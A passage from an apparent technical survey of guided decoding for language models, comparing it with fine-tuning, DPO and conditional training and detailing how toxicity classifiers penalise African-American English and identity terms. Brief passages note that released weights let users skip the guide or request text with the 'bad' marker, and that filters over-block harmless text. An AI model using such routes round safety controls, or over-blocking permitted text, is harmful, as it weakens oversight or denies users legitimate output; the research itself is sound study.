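Anyone who runs an open model has all of this access, but an API may provide only part of it. OpenAI's API returned 100 tokens for GPT-3, which was enough for GeDi and DExperts. It returned only five for GPT-3.5, and those may not include a suitable token for guidance to promote. Such limits vary between models and can change, so the only way to know whether a method will work is to check the provider's current documentation.

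Guided decoding through an API is also slow, because each token needs its own request. To guide GPT-3, Krause and colleagues sent the prompt, chose the next token themselves, added it to the prompt and sent the result again. A 200-token reply to a 500-token prompt takes 200 requests this way and about 120,000 tokens of input in total. An API that accepts changes to the logits would avoid the repeated requests only if the changes could depend on the text so far. A fixed list of changes for the whole reply allows no more than the constant word bonuses that Yang and Klein used as a baseline.

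### Speculative decoding

*Speculative decoding* speeds up a large model without changing its output distribution. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) describes one round. A small draft model writes $K$ tokens one after another, and the large model processes them in a single pass. The program accepts each drafted token $v$ with probability $\min(1, p(v)/q(v))$, where $p$ is the large model's probability and $q$ is the draft model's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafted tokens. It draws a replacement for the rejected token from a distribution proportional to $\max(p - q, 0)$, as *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains. If it accepts all $K$, it draws one more token from $p$. Each round therefore produces between 1 and $K + 1$ tokens for one pass of the large model.

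To combine this with guidance, the program has to use the guided distribution as $p$, because with the base model's probabilities the output would follow the unguided model. GeDi's and DExperts' guides are language models, so they can also process all $K$ drafted tokens in one pass. FUDGE's predictor would have to score 200 candidates at each position. PPLM doesn't fit this scheme, because it recalculates its changes to the stored keys and values before every token.

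Guidance also reduces the benefit, because the draft model predicts what the unguided model would write. The probability of accepting a drafted token is $\sum_v \min(p(v), q(v))$. In the four-word example for "The party was" from the discussion of GeDi, if the draft model matches the base model perfectly, the program accepts all drafted tokens without guidance, 71% at $\omega = 1$ and 42% at $\omega = 4$. If these rates held at every position, a round with $K = 4$ would produce an average of 5 tokens without guidance, 2.8 at $\omega = 1$ and 1.7 at $\omega = 4$.

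Guiding the draft model too would bring the acceptance rate back to 100% in this example. The guide would then have to run after each drafted token instead of once per round, though the program could reuse the guide's scores when checking the draft. Guiding both models would help most when the guide is much smaller than the base model.

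## Guided decoding compared with training the model

Training-time methods build the desired property into a model's weights before deployment. Several target the same distribution as guided decoding, so researchers can compare the two approaches by using the same base model and reward.

### Training on selected or labelled text

The simplest training-time method is to continue pretraining the model only on text that a classifier rates as acceptable. In the DExperts tests, this reduced GPT-2's toxicity less than GeDi or DExperts did. It also shifts the model toward the subjects and style of that text, so it doesn't target the base model's distribution conditioned on the attribute.

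Developers can also use a classifier from the start of training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. In separate experiments, they tried to reduce toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and violations of Python's style guide. An automatic scorer rated the training text for each of these problems.

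One method, filtering, dropped every document whose average score was too low. Another, *conditional training*, kept all the documents but put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence or line of code. When the trained model writes, the program supplies the "good" marker. CTRL's codes work the same way. In both cases, the model learns the distribution of its training data given the marker or code, so it needs no guide.

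Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The same classifier labelled the training sentences and scored the output, so the true improvement may be smaller. The team also tested adding the markers later in training. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers in only the second half, and 0.0023 with markers in only the last tenth. All three models were trained on about the same amount of text, so the difference comes from the timing. It is unknown whether the difference would be as large in a model hundreds of times the size.

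### Reinforcement learning and DPO

The usual algorithm for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is PPO (proximal policy optimization). It has the model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and makes the better ones more likely in small steps. Ideally, it results in $p^*$, the same distribution that reward-guided decoding aims for.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains the derivation. It starts from the earlier formula for the reward of an answer $y$, $\beta \log\frac{p^*(y)}{P(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Preferences depend only on differences in reward, and two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z$, so it cancels. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi$, in place of $p^*$ and minimizes

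$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{P(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{P(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

Even a mild preference requires a large change in the probability of a whole answer. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 75% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the first answer over the second by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Spread over 100 tokens, this is a factor of only 1.12 per token.

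GenARM, the guided method that uses a language model as its reward model, trains that reward model with nearly the same loss as DPO. The only important difference is that GenARM's loss omits the base model's probabilities $P(y_w)$ and $P(y_l)$, because GenARM accounts for the base model during decoding rather than during training.

*GenARM* proves that a reward written as a log-probability can represent any preferences that other rewards can. Subtracting the same constant from the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves every preference unchanged, and a suitable constant turns any reward into a log-probability. But the proof applies to whole answers, and combining two models one token at a time still introduces the rescaling error described earlier.

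### Distilling a target distribution into the weights

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, define the target distribution and then train a model to match it. For a strict rule, let $b(x)$ be 1 if a text obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. The target is then $p(x) \propto P(x)\,b(x)$, the same distribution that rejection sampling produces.

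Their method can also control proportions across many texts, for example by requiring that half of all biographies be about women. Of the distributions that meet such a requirement, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. It has the form

$$p(x) \propto P(x)\,e^{\lambda \phi(x)},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if not. If 20% of the base model's biographies are about women, the odds have to rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so $e^\lambda = 4$. The relative probabilities within each group stay the same. Once $\lambda$ is known, a guided decoder could use $\lambda\phi(x)$ as its reward and aim at the same target.

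To train the model $\pi$, the program samples texts from a proposal distribution $q$ and, for each one, takes a step that raises $\log \pi(x)$. For a strict rule, the step size is proportional to $P(x)\,b(x)/q(x)$. At first $q$ is the base model, so acceptable texts get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, which means the model trains only on the acceptable samples. Whenever $\pi$ gets closer to the target than $q$, the program replaces $q$ with $\pi$, and the next samples contain more acceptable text. The weights correct for this change. For example, if $q$ is twice as likely as the base model to produce a particular acceptable text, that text gets a weight of 1/2.

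This procedure minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, so it mainly penalizes the model for giving too little probability to texts that are likely under the target. Reinforcement learning minimizes the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p^*)$, so models trained toward the same distribution by the two methods can make different errors.

Zhao and colleagues, whose measurements appear in the discussion of twisted SMC, made a matched comparison between training and guided decoding. DPG, the distillation algorithm that Khalifa and colleagues built on, came closer to the target than FUDGE in all three tasks, but it clearly beat the guide trained by contrastive learning only on infilling. The quality of the guide mattered more than whether the control came from training or decoding.

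### Controlled Decoding against PPO and DPO

For larger tasks, researchers can't measure the distance to the target, so they compare how much reward each method gains at a given KL divergence from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues compared Controlled Decoding, PPO, DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO) this way. Every method started from PaLM 2-XXS and used the same reward within each task. They trained several PPO, DPO and IPO models with different penalties, but for Controlled Decoding they only had to change the guidance strength or the number of samples.

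In the first task, the reward was the length of the reply, which a program can measure exactly. Token-by-token guidance gave longer replies than PPO, DPO or IPO at the same divergence. Choosing among blocks of text did even better and matched best-of-$K$ sampling. With six candidate blocks at a time, it gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-$K$ with 50 complete replies.

The second task was to make replies more helpful and harmless, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. Here token-by-token guidance had little advantage over the trained models. Choosing among blocks improved results substantially, although best-of-$K$ still did better.

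The guides were probably the problem. Given two finished answers, they picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. A guide this inaccurate on finished answers is unlikely to do better on partial ones.

The team's way of measuring divergence didn't favour guidance. For the block method, they used a formula that gives only an upper limit. They also compared divergence over whole replies, which PPO and DPO optimize directly, while Controlled Decoding is designed around single tokens.

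But choosing among $K$ blocks takes about $K$ times as much generation as one reply from a trained model. Mudgal and colleagues therefore also used the same budget to generate $K$ replies from a DPO-trained model and keep the best. On length, the block method still won for $K = 4$, 8 and 16. On helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing among blocks from a DPO-trained model worked as well as choosing among whole replies from it, with $K = 4$ for both. The advantage over training is therefore clearest for length, which is easy to predict, and smaller for helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward that chatbot developers care about.

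Combining training with guidance saved computation. Choosing among eight blocks from the DPO model gave about the same result as choosing among 32 from the original model, at a total divergence of about 5. The guide's training data included no text from the DPO model.

### GenARM against DPO

*GenARM* reports an experiment with more closely matched training data. The researchers started from a LLaMA 7B model that others had fine-tuned on preferred answers from HH-RLHF. They trained a DPO model and GenARM's guide on the same comparisons, each for one pass through the data. GPT-4 then compared answers to 300 prompts. The table also includes three older guided methods, which used an existing reward model.

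| Guided method | Preferred to DPO | Tied | DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

GenARM's lead over DPO is about nine prompts out of 300, which could easily be chance, so the result is best read as a tie. The other three methods clearly lost. All three scored unfinished answers with reward models trained on finished ones, which suggests that whether guided decoding can match training the language model depends on how the guide is trained. The test limited answers to 128 tokens, so it doesn't cover long ones.

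GenARM fell behind DPO when the base model was much larger than its guide. It trained a guide from the 7-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, an open chat model, and used it on versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, comparing each with an existing DPO model of the same size. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts, the guided model beat the DPO model at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, guidance gave a little over 70% of the improvement that DPO gave. This may still be worthwhile for someone who can't afford to train the large model.

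### Guides that lower performance

All these tests used guides that their designers had trained for the purpose. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) used an existing chat model as the guide instead. They tested *nudging*, a method by Fei and colleagues in which a small chat model guides a larger base model that has had no chat training. If the base model's most probable token has a probability below 0.4, the program uses the small model's most probable token. Otherwise it keeps the base model's.

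The team combined three guides (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B) with three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. For some combinations, they also tested the developers' own fine-tuned version of the base model. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly in samples of 100. GSM8K tests arithmetic, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions.

| Base model | Guide | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
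|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| | Qwen | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| | Gemma | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| | Llama | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| | Fine-tuned instead | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| | Qwen | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| | Gemma | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| | Llama | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| | Fine-tuned instead | 0.86 | 0.70 |

On arithmetic, every guide in the table helped, but the best guided result was 19 points below the fine-tuned model. On TruthfulQA, all three guides lowered Llama's score, by 7 to 13 points, though with 100 questions the smallest of these declines could be due to chance. Fine-tuning improved both scores for both models. These results compare the options open to someone who has these models, but they don't compare the two methods on equal data, because the developers' fine-tuning of the large models involved far more than a small guide can pass on.

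Guidance could fail even when the guide came from the base model's own family. Pairing a Qwen guide with a Qwen base model lowered performance on all six tests. The share of the guide's tokens to which the base model assigned high probability also didn't predict whether guidance would work.

How often the guide intervened was a better warning sign. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest (a safety test), model pairs with more interventions did significantly worse, and performance generally began to suffer when the guide supplied more than 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that the guide, a small model, is often just as uncertain as the base model at the points where it intervenes, and that a bad token then leads to text that makes the base model uncertain again, triggering another intervention. Each correlation is based on only nine pairs of models, but developers can measure the intervention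 rate on a few examples before running a full test.

Limiting the number of interventions doesn't solve the problem. When the team rejected all guidance beyond 15% of the tokens, GSM8K scores fell for all four model pairs they tried, for example from 0.54 to 0.46 for Qwen guiding Gemma. A high intervention rate seems to be a symptom of poor guidance, and the limit blocks good suggestions as well as bad ones.

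Their own remedy, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities at uncertain positions instead of replacing one token with another:

$$P_{\text{blend}}(v) = \alpha\,P_g(v) + (1-\alpha)\,P(v).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is roughly the guide's highest probability divided by the sum of both models' highest probabilities. If the base model's highest probability is 0.3 and the guide's is 0.9, then $\alpha$ is at least 0.75. The guide's most likely token then gets a probability of at least 0.675, so it is always the most likely token in the blend too. BlendIn therefore reduces the guide's influence when the guide's highest probability is low, but not when the guide gives a high probability to a wrong token.

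On the samples of 100 questions, BlendIn raised Qwen and Llama's GSM8K score from 0.27 to 0.31. On the full test sets, its gains over nudging were at most 0.02 and within the margin of error. The results are also unstable. When Qwen guided Llama on XSTest, nudging scored 0.03 on the sample and 0.52 on the full set, which is far too large a difference to come from random sampling. The evidence that guidance can fail is more convincing than the evidence that BlendIn fixes the problem.

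### Changing the strength or the attribute

Guided decoding has its clearest advantage after deployment. An operator can change the guidance strength between one answer and the next, while PPO and DPO need a new training run for each value of $\beta$. The same applies to the balance between several goals. GenARM trains one guide $P_i$ per goal and samples from

$$q(v) \propto P(v \mid x_{<t}) \prod_i P_i(v \mid x_{<t})^{\alpha_i/\beta},$$

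where a user can set the weights $\alpha_i$.

The team tested this with separate guides for helpfulness and harmlessness on Alpaca 7B, an early open chatbot. The guided model did about as well as reinforcement learning with a new training run for each balance between the two goals. It did better than *rewarded soups*, which trains one model per goal and averages their weights. When asked how to post a tweet that seems to come from the president, a model trained only for helpfulness explained how, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. The guided model advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

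Running a separate guide for every goal takes more compute as goals are added. To avoid this, *PARM* (2025) uses a single reward model that takes the weight of each goal as an input, and *UniARM* (2026) continues this work.

When Mudgal and colleagues guided a model toward helpful and harmless replies, the replies also became longer. They used the same flexibility to correct this by adding a length penalty during decoding, which brought the length back to normal but reduced the improvement in quality. A developer has to change the reward and train again to correct such an effect in a trained model.

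A trained model isn't completely fixed, however. The ratio $p^*(x)/P(x)$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so

$$P(x)\left(\frac{p^*(x)}{P(x)}\right)^{k} \propto P(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

Someone who has both the trained model and the original can therefore adjust the strength by changing $k$. This is the DExperts formula with the trained model as the expert and the original as the anti-expert. It takes two passes per token, and it is approximate because it is applied one token at a time.

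### Unrelated abilities

Training for one property can affect everything else the model does, because the model uses the same weights for every task. The damage depends on the method. In pretraining experiments by Korbak and colleagues, conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, and nearly as well on a set of language-understanding tests. Filtering did more harm in two of the three experiments, measured by how far the model's output was from GPT-3's. On programming problems, most methods that used feedback, including conditional training, did worse than ordinary pretraining.

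A guide leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it can change any answer while it is running, so the model's other abilities are protected only when the guide is off. Einbinder and colleagues found that ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS made answers less helpful and less safe on prompts that the unguided model had answered safely. Some loss of safety would appear even if the unguided model answered again, because a prompt that gets one safe answer won't always get another. The loss of helpfulness is harder to explain this way. An operator can, however, run a guide only where it is needed, such as on one type of request.

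### Unfamiliar text

Guides and trained models can both fail on text unlike their training data. A guide can have this problem even on familiar topics, because it usually learns from text that the unguided model or a person wrote but has to judge prefixes produced under its own guidance. The stronger the guidance, the less these prefixes resemble the guide's training data. PPO avoids this mismatch by scoring the model's own text throughout training.

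Guides can transfer well between similar base models. Mudgal and colleagues trained theirs for PaLM 2-XXS and used them with two larger PaLM 2 models, where choosing among blocks still did about as well as best-of-$K$ sampling. But not every guide transfers well. Gan and colleagues found failures, some of them within one model family.

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well DPO copes with unfamiliar prompts. Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training by having another language model search for prompts likely to produce bad output. After ten rounds, conditionally trained models still did up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information. But their scores got worse with each round without levelling off, so training reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

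### Long answers and reasoning

In long answers, a guide has more chances to make mistakes, and each mistake becomes part of the text that both models read next. According to *GenARM*, ARGS often produced gibberish as answers got longer. GenARM itself held up better on AlpacaEval 2, but the team left mathematics and programming to future work.

In comparisons on mathematics, fine-tuned models have usually beaten guided ones by a wide margin. The guided model fell far short of the fine-tuned one both in the GSM8K results above and in those for proxy-tuning. In both studies the guide was a much smaller model. Such a guide can steer the larger model toward working through a problem step by step, but it may not identify which step is correct.

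Guiding decoding with a reward model can improve reasoning if the reward model is good enough. In Lin and Zhang's tests, ARGS raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 44.1% to 51.4%. With the 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 37.3%. Both chat models had already been fine-tuned, so the results show that guidance can improve a model even after training. The study didn't train the models further on the same reward, so we can't tell from it how guidance compares with more training.

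### Without the guide

An operator can restore the original model exactly by switching the guide off. This makes mistakes easy to reverse, but the protection exists only where someone runs the guide. A company that offers a model through its own servers can make sure the guide runs, but once it releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the guide.

Changes made by training stay in the released weights, but Einbinder and colleagues note that later fine-tuning can damage a model's alignment. Conditional training has a more direct weakness. The model learns from both good and bad text under separate markers, so a person with the weights can ask for bad text by supplying the "bad" marker. Filtering gives the model less unwanted text to learn from, but it also weakens other abilities, as described above.

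### Deployed assistants

Einbinder and colleagues call fine-tuning on examples, followed by reinforcement learning or a related method, the leading approach to alignment. They treat classifiers that check and block prompts or answers as a separate technique, which doesn't determine what the model writes instead. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues described such filters as widely adopted. They also mention that Google had good results reducing toxicity in PaLM 2 by adding control markers to a fraction of the pretraining data.

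None of this shows whether a particular company also reweights tokens in its assistant today. Users can't easily tell from the answers, because guided text looks like the output of a model trained to write that way.

The two methods can also be combined. Einbinder and colleagues started from chat models that had already gone through preference training, and Value-Filtered Decoding still raised the share of harmless answers in all three test collections.

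## Biased classifiers and damage to harmless text

Guides and training-time methods often learn from the same labelled comments, such as Jigsaw's. In that data, the "toxic" label correlates with features that aren't toxic in themselves, such as the word "gay" or spellings typical of African-American English. A guide that learns this correlation makes harmless text with these features less likely.

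### From a biased label to the next token

An attribute predictor trained on people's labels estimates how likely annotators are to accept the finished text. Guided decoding uses this estimate $\hat P$ as if it were the true probability of the attribute. At each step, guidance with strength $\omega$ multiplies the odds of token $u$ against token $v$ by

$$\left(\frac{\hat P(a \mid x_{<t}, u)}{\hat P(a \mid x_{<t}, v)}\right)^{\omega}.$$

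Suppose $v$ is a neutral word with an estimate of 0.98. The table shows this multiplier for two made-up cases in which $u$ has a lower estimate.

| Reason for the lower estimate | Estimate for $u$ | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 4$ | $\omega = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model follows $u$ with abuse 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Annotators wrongly reject 30% of texts with $u$ | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.00004 |

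In the first case, guidance at $\omega = 1$ correctly removes the abusive endings and preserves the relative probabilities of the harmless texts. A higher exponent also removes harmless texts. In the second case, guidance is wrong even at $\omega = 1$, and a higher exponent magnifies the error. GeDi's recommended $\omega$ of 30 is less extreme than it looks in the last column, because GeDi's root weakens the exponent in longer texts.

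DExperts applies the penalty again for each suspect token. If a dialect spelling is 1.5 times as common in toxic comments as in clean ones, then at $\alpha = 2$ its weight falls by a factor of 2.25. The weight of a sentence with five such spellings falls by a factor of about 58, before rescaling.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues give two reasons for the correlation in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). Crowd workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear often in toxic text. The second reason applies even if every label is correct. A predictor trained on data where "Muslim" appears mostly in hostile comments predicts a hostile ending when it encounters the word, even though the base model might have continued with a recipe for Eid.

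### Tests on dialect and identity terms

Xu and colleagues tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi, fine-tuning on clean text, and output filtering, which generates ten texts and keeps the least toxic. All four used Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset. To measure the damage, they calculated the perplexity of existing harmless tweets under each modified model. One set of tweets was in African-American English, and another had the same content in White-aligned English, their term for the mainstream variety. A third set contained words for minorities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

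With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets that mentioned minorities. These factors apply to each token, so a typical ten-token phrase became about 1,700 times less likely in the first set and 2.2 million times less likely in the second. Part of the increase is probably because the guides were trained on comments and tested on tweets, but that mismatch applies to both sets.

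Stronger guidance widened the perplexity gap between dialects. Without guidance, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's $\omega$, this ratio grew to almost 400.

The main perplexity tests of GeDi used $\omega = 0.3$ because the default of 30 gave nearly infinite perplexity, which can happen if the guided model assigns even one word of a tweet a probability close to zero. The main results therefore describe guidance a hundred times weaker than GeDi's designers recommended, and they probably understate the damage at normal settings.

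Crowd workers also compared the four methods' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with ordinary GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity. But more than 80% of the annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the opening than GPT-2's. They preferred GeDi on relevance half as often for African-American openings as for White-aligned ones. One GeDi continuation read "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

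Other methods have the same problem. Fine-tuning on clean text also raised perplexity disproportionately on dialect and identity terms. Output filtering doesn't change token probabilities, so the perplexity test doesn't apply to it, but its continuations were also worse for African-American openings. All four methods share the labelled data, which Xu and colleagues blame for the bias. They didn't repeat the tests with corrected labels, so some of the dialect gap could come from GPT-2 modelling the dialect poorly. That is a weaker explanation for the results on tweets about minorities, which needn't be in dialect.

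### Automatic scores after strong detoxification

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared Perspective's scores with human judgements. They trained a base model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They tested an output filter that draws up to four texts, a training filter that removes documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, and PPLM. The strictest training filter kept 22% of the documents. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings.

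| Version | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Human raters agreed that the methods made the text less toxic on average. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. These included a description of a Belgian-style ale, scored at 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, scored at 0.95.

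As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of a classifier's warnings are false, even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 40 texts in 1,000 are toxic, about 77% of its warnings are correct. If detoxification reduces the 40 to 2, only about 14% are correct. Beyond that point, a lower toxicity score may mean only that the model avoids harmless words that trigger false alarms.

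The word "gay" seems to be one of them. It appeared in 0.7% of the unmodified model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of outputs scoring above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

### Losses on ordinary text and on marginalised groups

Welbl and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary text only for the training filter, so these figures don't apply to PPLM. With the strictest filter, the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) rose from 2.30 to 2.47 on the least toxic web pages and from 2.62 to 3.52 on the most toxic. Accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, while an unfiltered model less than a third of the size scored 41.9%. Losing 78% of the training documents may explain some of this, although the team saw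 no sign of overfitting.

Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors was almost the same (3.412 and 3.414), but filtering raised it more for women. Of the four ethnic groups in the test, Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on African-American English than on White-aligned English, widening a gap that existed before filtering (5.53 against 4.77).

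Perspective's scores for the model's output also depended on the dialect of the prompt. For the filtered model, toxicity probability was 0.22 after African-American tweets and 0.14 after White-aligned ones. Human raters found no clear difference, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04, but they rated only 100 texts for each dialect.

A small change in loss doesn't rule out bias. Suppose an output filter accepts texts it dislikes with probability $\epsilon$. It can reduce the probability of a text of $n$ tokens by at most a factor of $\epsilon$, so the loss per token rises by at most

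$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}.$$

For $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.18, so perplexity rises by at most about 20%. A filter could therefore remove practically every text about female actors and barely change perplexity. Large gaps such as those Xu and colleagues found are evidence of bias, but a method with small gaps can still be biased.

### When the guide and the evaluator make the same mistakes

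If the evaluator was trained on labels like the guide's, it counts the guide's mistakes as successes. In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, four are openly abusive, four are abusive in a veiled way, and four are harmless but written in dialect. Both classifiers flag the open abuse and the dialect but miss the veiled abuse. If the guide prevents everything it would flag, measured toxicity falls from 8% to zero. True toxicity falls only from 8% to about 4%, and the guide also removes the harmless dialect.

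Tests of guided decoding often have this weakness. GeDi and SASA, for example, were trained on Jigsaw's comments. Welbl and colleagues deliberately used a different classifier for their output filter, but it was also trained on Civil Comments. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) reports scores from Perspective and from the classifier that guided the text, but only on 20-token continuations. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), which presents another method for reducing toxicity during generation, warns that automatic evaluators may be biased and that its results don't guarantee safety.

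Switching to another commercial classifier may not help much. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services in 2024, including Perspective and OpenAI's. All five missed much of the hate speech that avoids slurs. They also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and *counter-speech*, which challenges hateful statements. When only the identity term in a neutral sentence changed, scores were generally higher for minorities, most consistently for LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

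Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which resembles its training data, with 3.3% false alarms and 20.9% misses. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of veiled hate speech, it had only 1.2% false alarms but missed 75.4% of the hateful statements. Toxicity probability uses the same kind of yes-or-no cutoff, so most such statements would count as harmless.

However, Perspective's scores contain more information than its yes-or-no labels. On ToxiGen, a hateful statement scored higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time. Guided decoding uses the scores rather than a cutoff, so it may still steer the model away from some of the hateful text that the evaluation misses.

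### Harm that depends on context

Most toxicity classifiers respond to rude wording, and some tests cover only that. The PAN 2025 detoxification challenge, in which systems rewrite offensive sentences in 15 languages, counts only explicit toxicity. It excludes sarcasm and coded hate speech, according to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025). False medical advice in polite language would also pass a toxicity test.

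Whether a text is harmful can depend on its last word or two. Welbl and colleagues gave their annotators two endings for the sentence "Poor people don't deserve to live in". It is toxic with "nice houses" but not with "squalor". A guide can handle this case because it can lower the probability of the toxic ending. The 20-token limit in RealToxicityPrompts may cut a text off before that point. It can also cut a word in half, which may make a harmless word look like an obscenity. With longer continuations, Perspective's scores agreed more closely with human ratings.

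Counter-speech, such as an article that quotes an insult to refute it, looks abusive until the refutation begins. A classifier guiding the model may therefore suppress the quotation and the article with it. A classifier that predicted the exact probability that the finished text would be abusive would take the likely refutation into account. Hartmann and colleagues found that moderation services often misjudge counter-speech even when given the full text, so their ratings would be poor labels for training such a classifier.

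A set of instructions can also be dangerous when each step is harmless on its own. A perfect predictor would lower its safety estimate as the answer headed towards the dangerous combination, but a learned one may keep the estimate high until the last steps. By then, a user watching the text appear has read most of the answer, and few natural continuations may be safe.

Whether a text is toxic can depend on information that isn't in it. Welbl and colleagues' raters were unsure how to judge reclaimed slurs without knowing who was speaking, and whether neutral reports of war or crime counted as toxic. A better predictor can't settle such cases, so developers have to decide what the application should allow.

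### Better labels and more selective guidance

Xu and colleagues suggest changing how annotators label text, which can cost more, or training classifiers to ignore misleading correlations. They describe existing methods for training such classifiers as far from perfect.

Replacing toxicity labels with general human preferences doesn't solve the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers, both in the original mainstream English and in automatic translations into African-American English. The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the translations, and the decline was significant for 12 of the models. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher, but it scored the answer that revealed the PIN higher when the same question left out the word "is", as the dialect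 allows. A guide based on this reward model could make answers less safe for people who write that way.

All 17 reward models scored the mainstream English versions higher than the translations into African-American English, but unnatural translation may explain some of the gap. On pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher and nine scored African-American English higher. Mire and colleagues scored the texts without a prompt, which isn't how reward models normally work, so neither result settles whether the models are biased against African-American English.

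*Not Safe for All* (2026) separates the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar text in safety filters for image generators. It compares dialect prompts with prompts containing typing errors that change the model's internal representation by a similar amount. The paper attributes the bias to the components that process text, because images made without a filter hardly differed between dialects. The same comparison would be useful for guided decoding, where Xu and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two effects.

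New labels can help where existing classifiers have had little suitable data. *AfriGuard* (2026) introduces a safety dataset for African languages. In these languages, specialised safety classifiers did worse than general-purpose language models, either blocking harmless requests or missing harmful ones. Training on the new data produced efficient classifiers for them.

Another remedy is to guide only when the risk is high, as Einbinder and colleagues do with Value-Filtered Decoding. But their limit on unnecessary interventions is an average over all prompts. A filter could disturb 2% of the safe answers for 90% of users and 32% for the other 10%, and still average 5%. Developers could set a separate threshold for each dialect if they had enough safe examples of each. The risk estimate also comes from a classifier, so biased labels would trigger guidance where it isn't needed.

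Human evaluation can reveal these errors, but only if the raters understand the text. Crowd workers who misread a dialect would repeat the mistake that created the biased labels. Welbl and colleagues' raters agreed only moderately (0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The work is also unpleasant, and in a survey 62% of the raters said it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

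### Refusal of harmless requests

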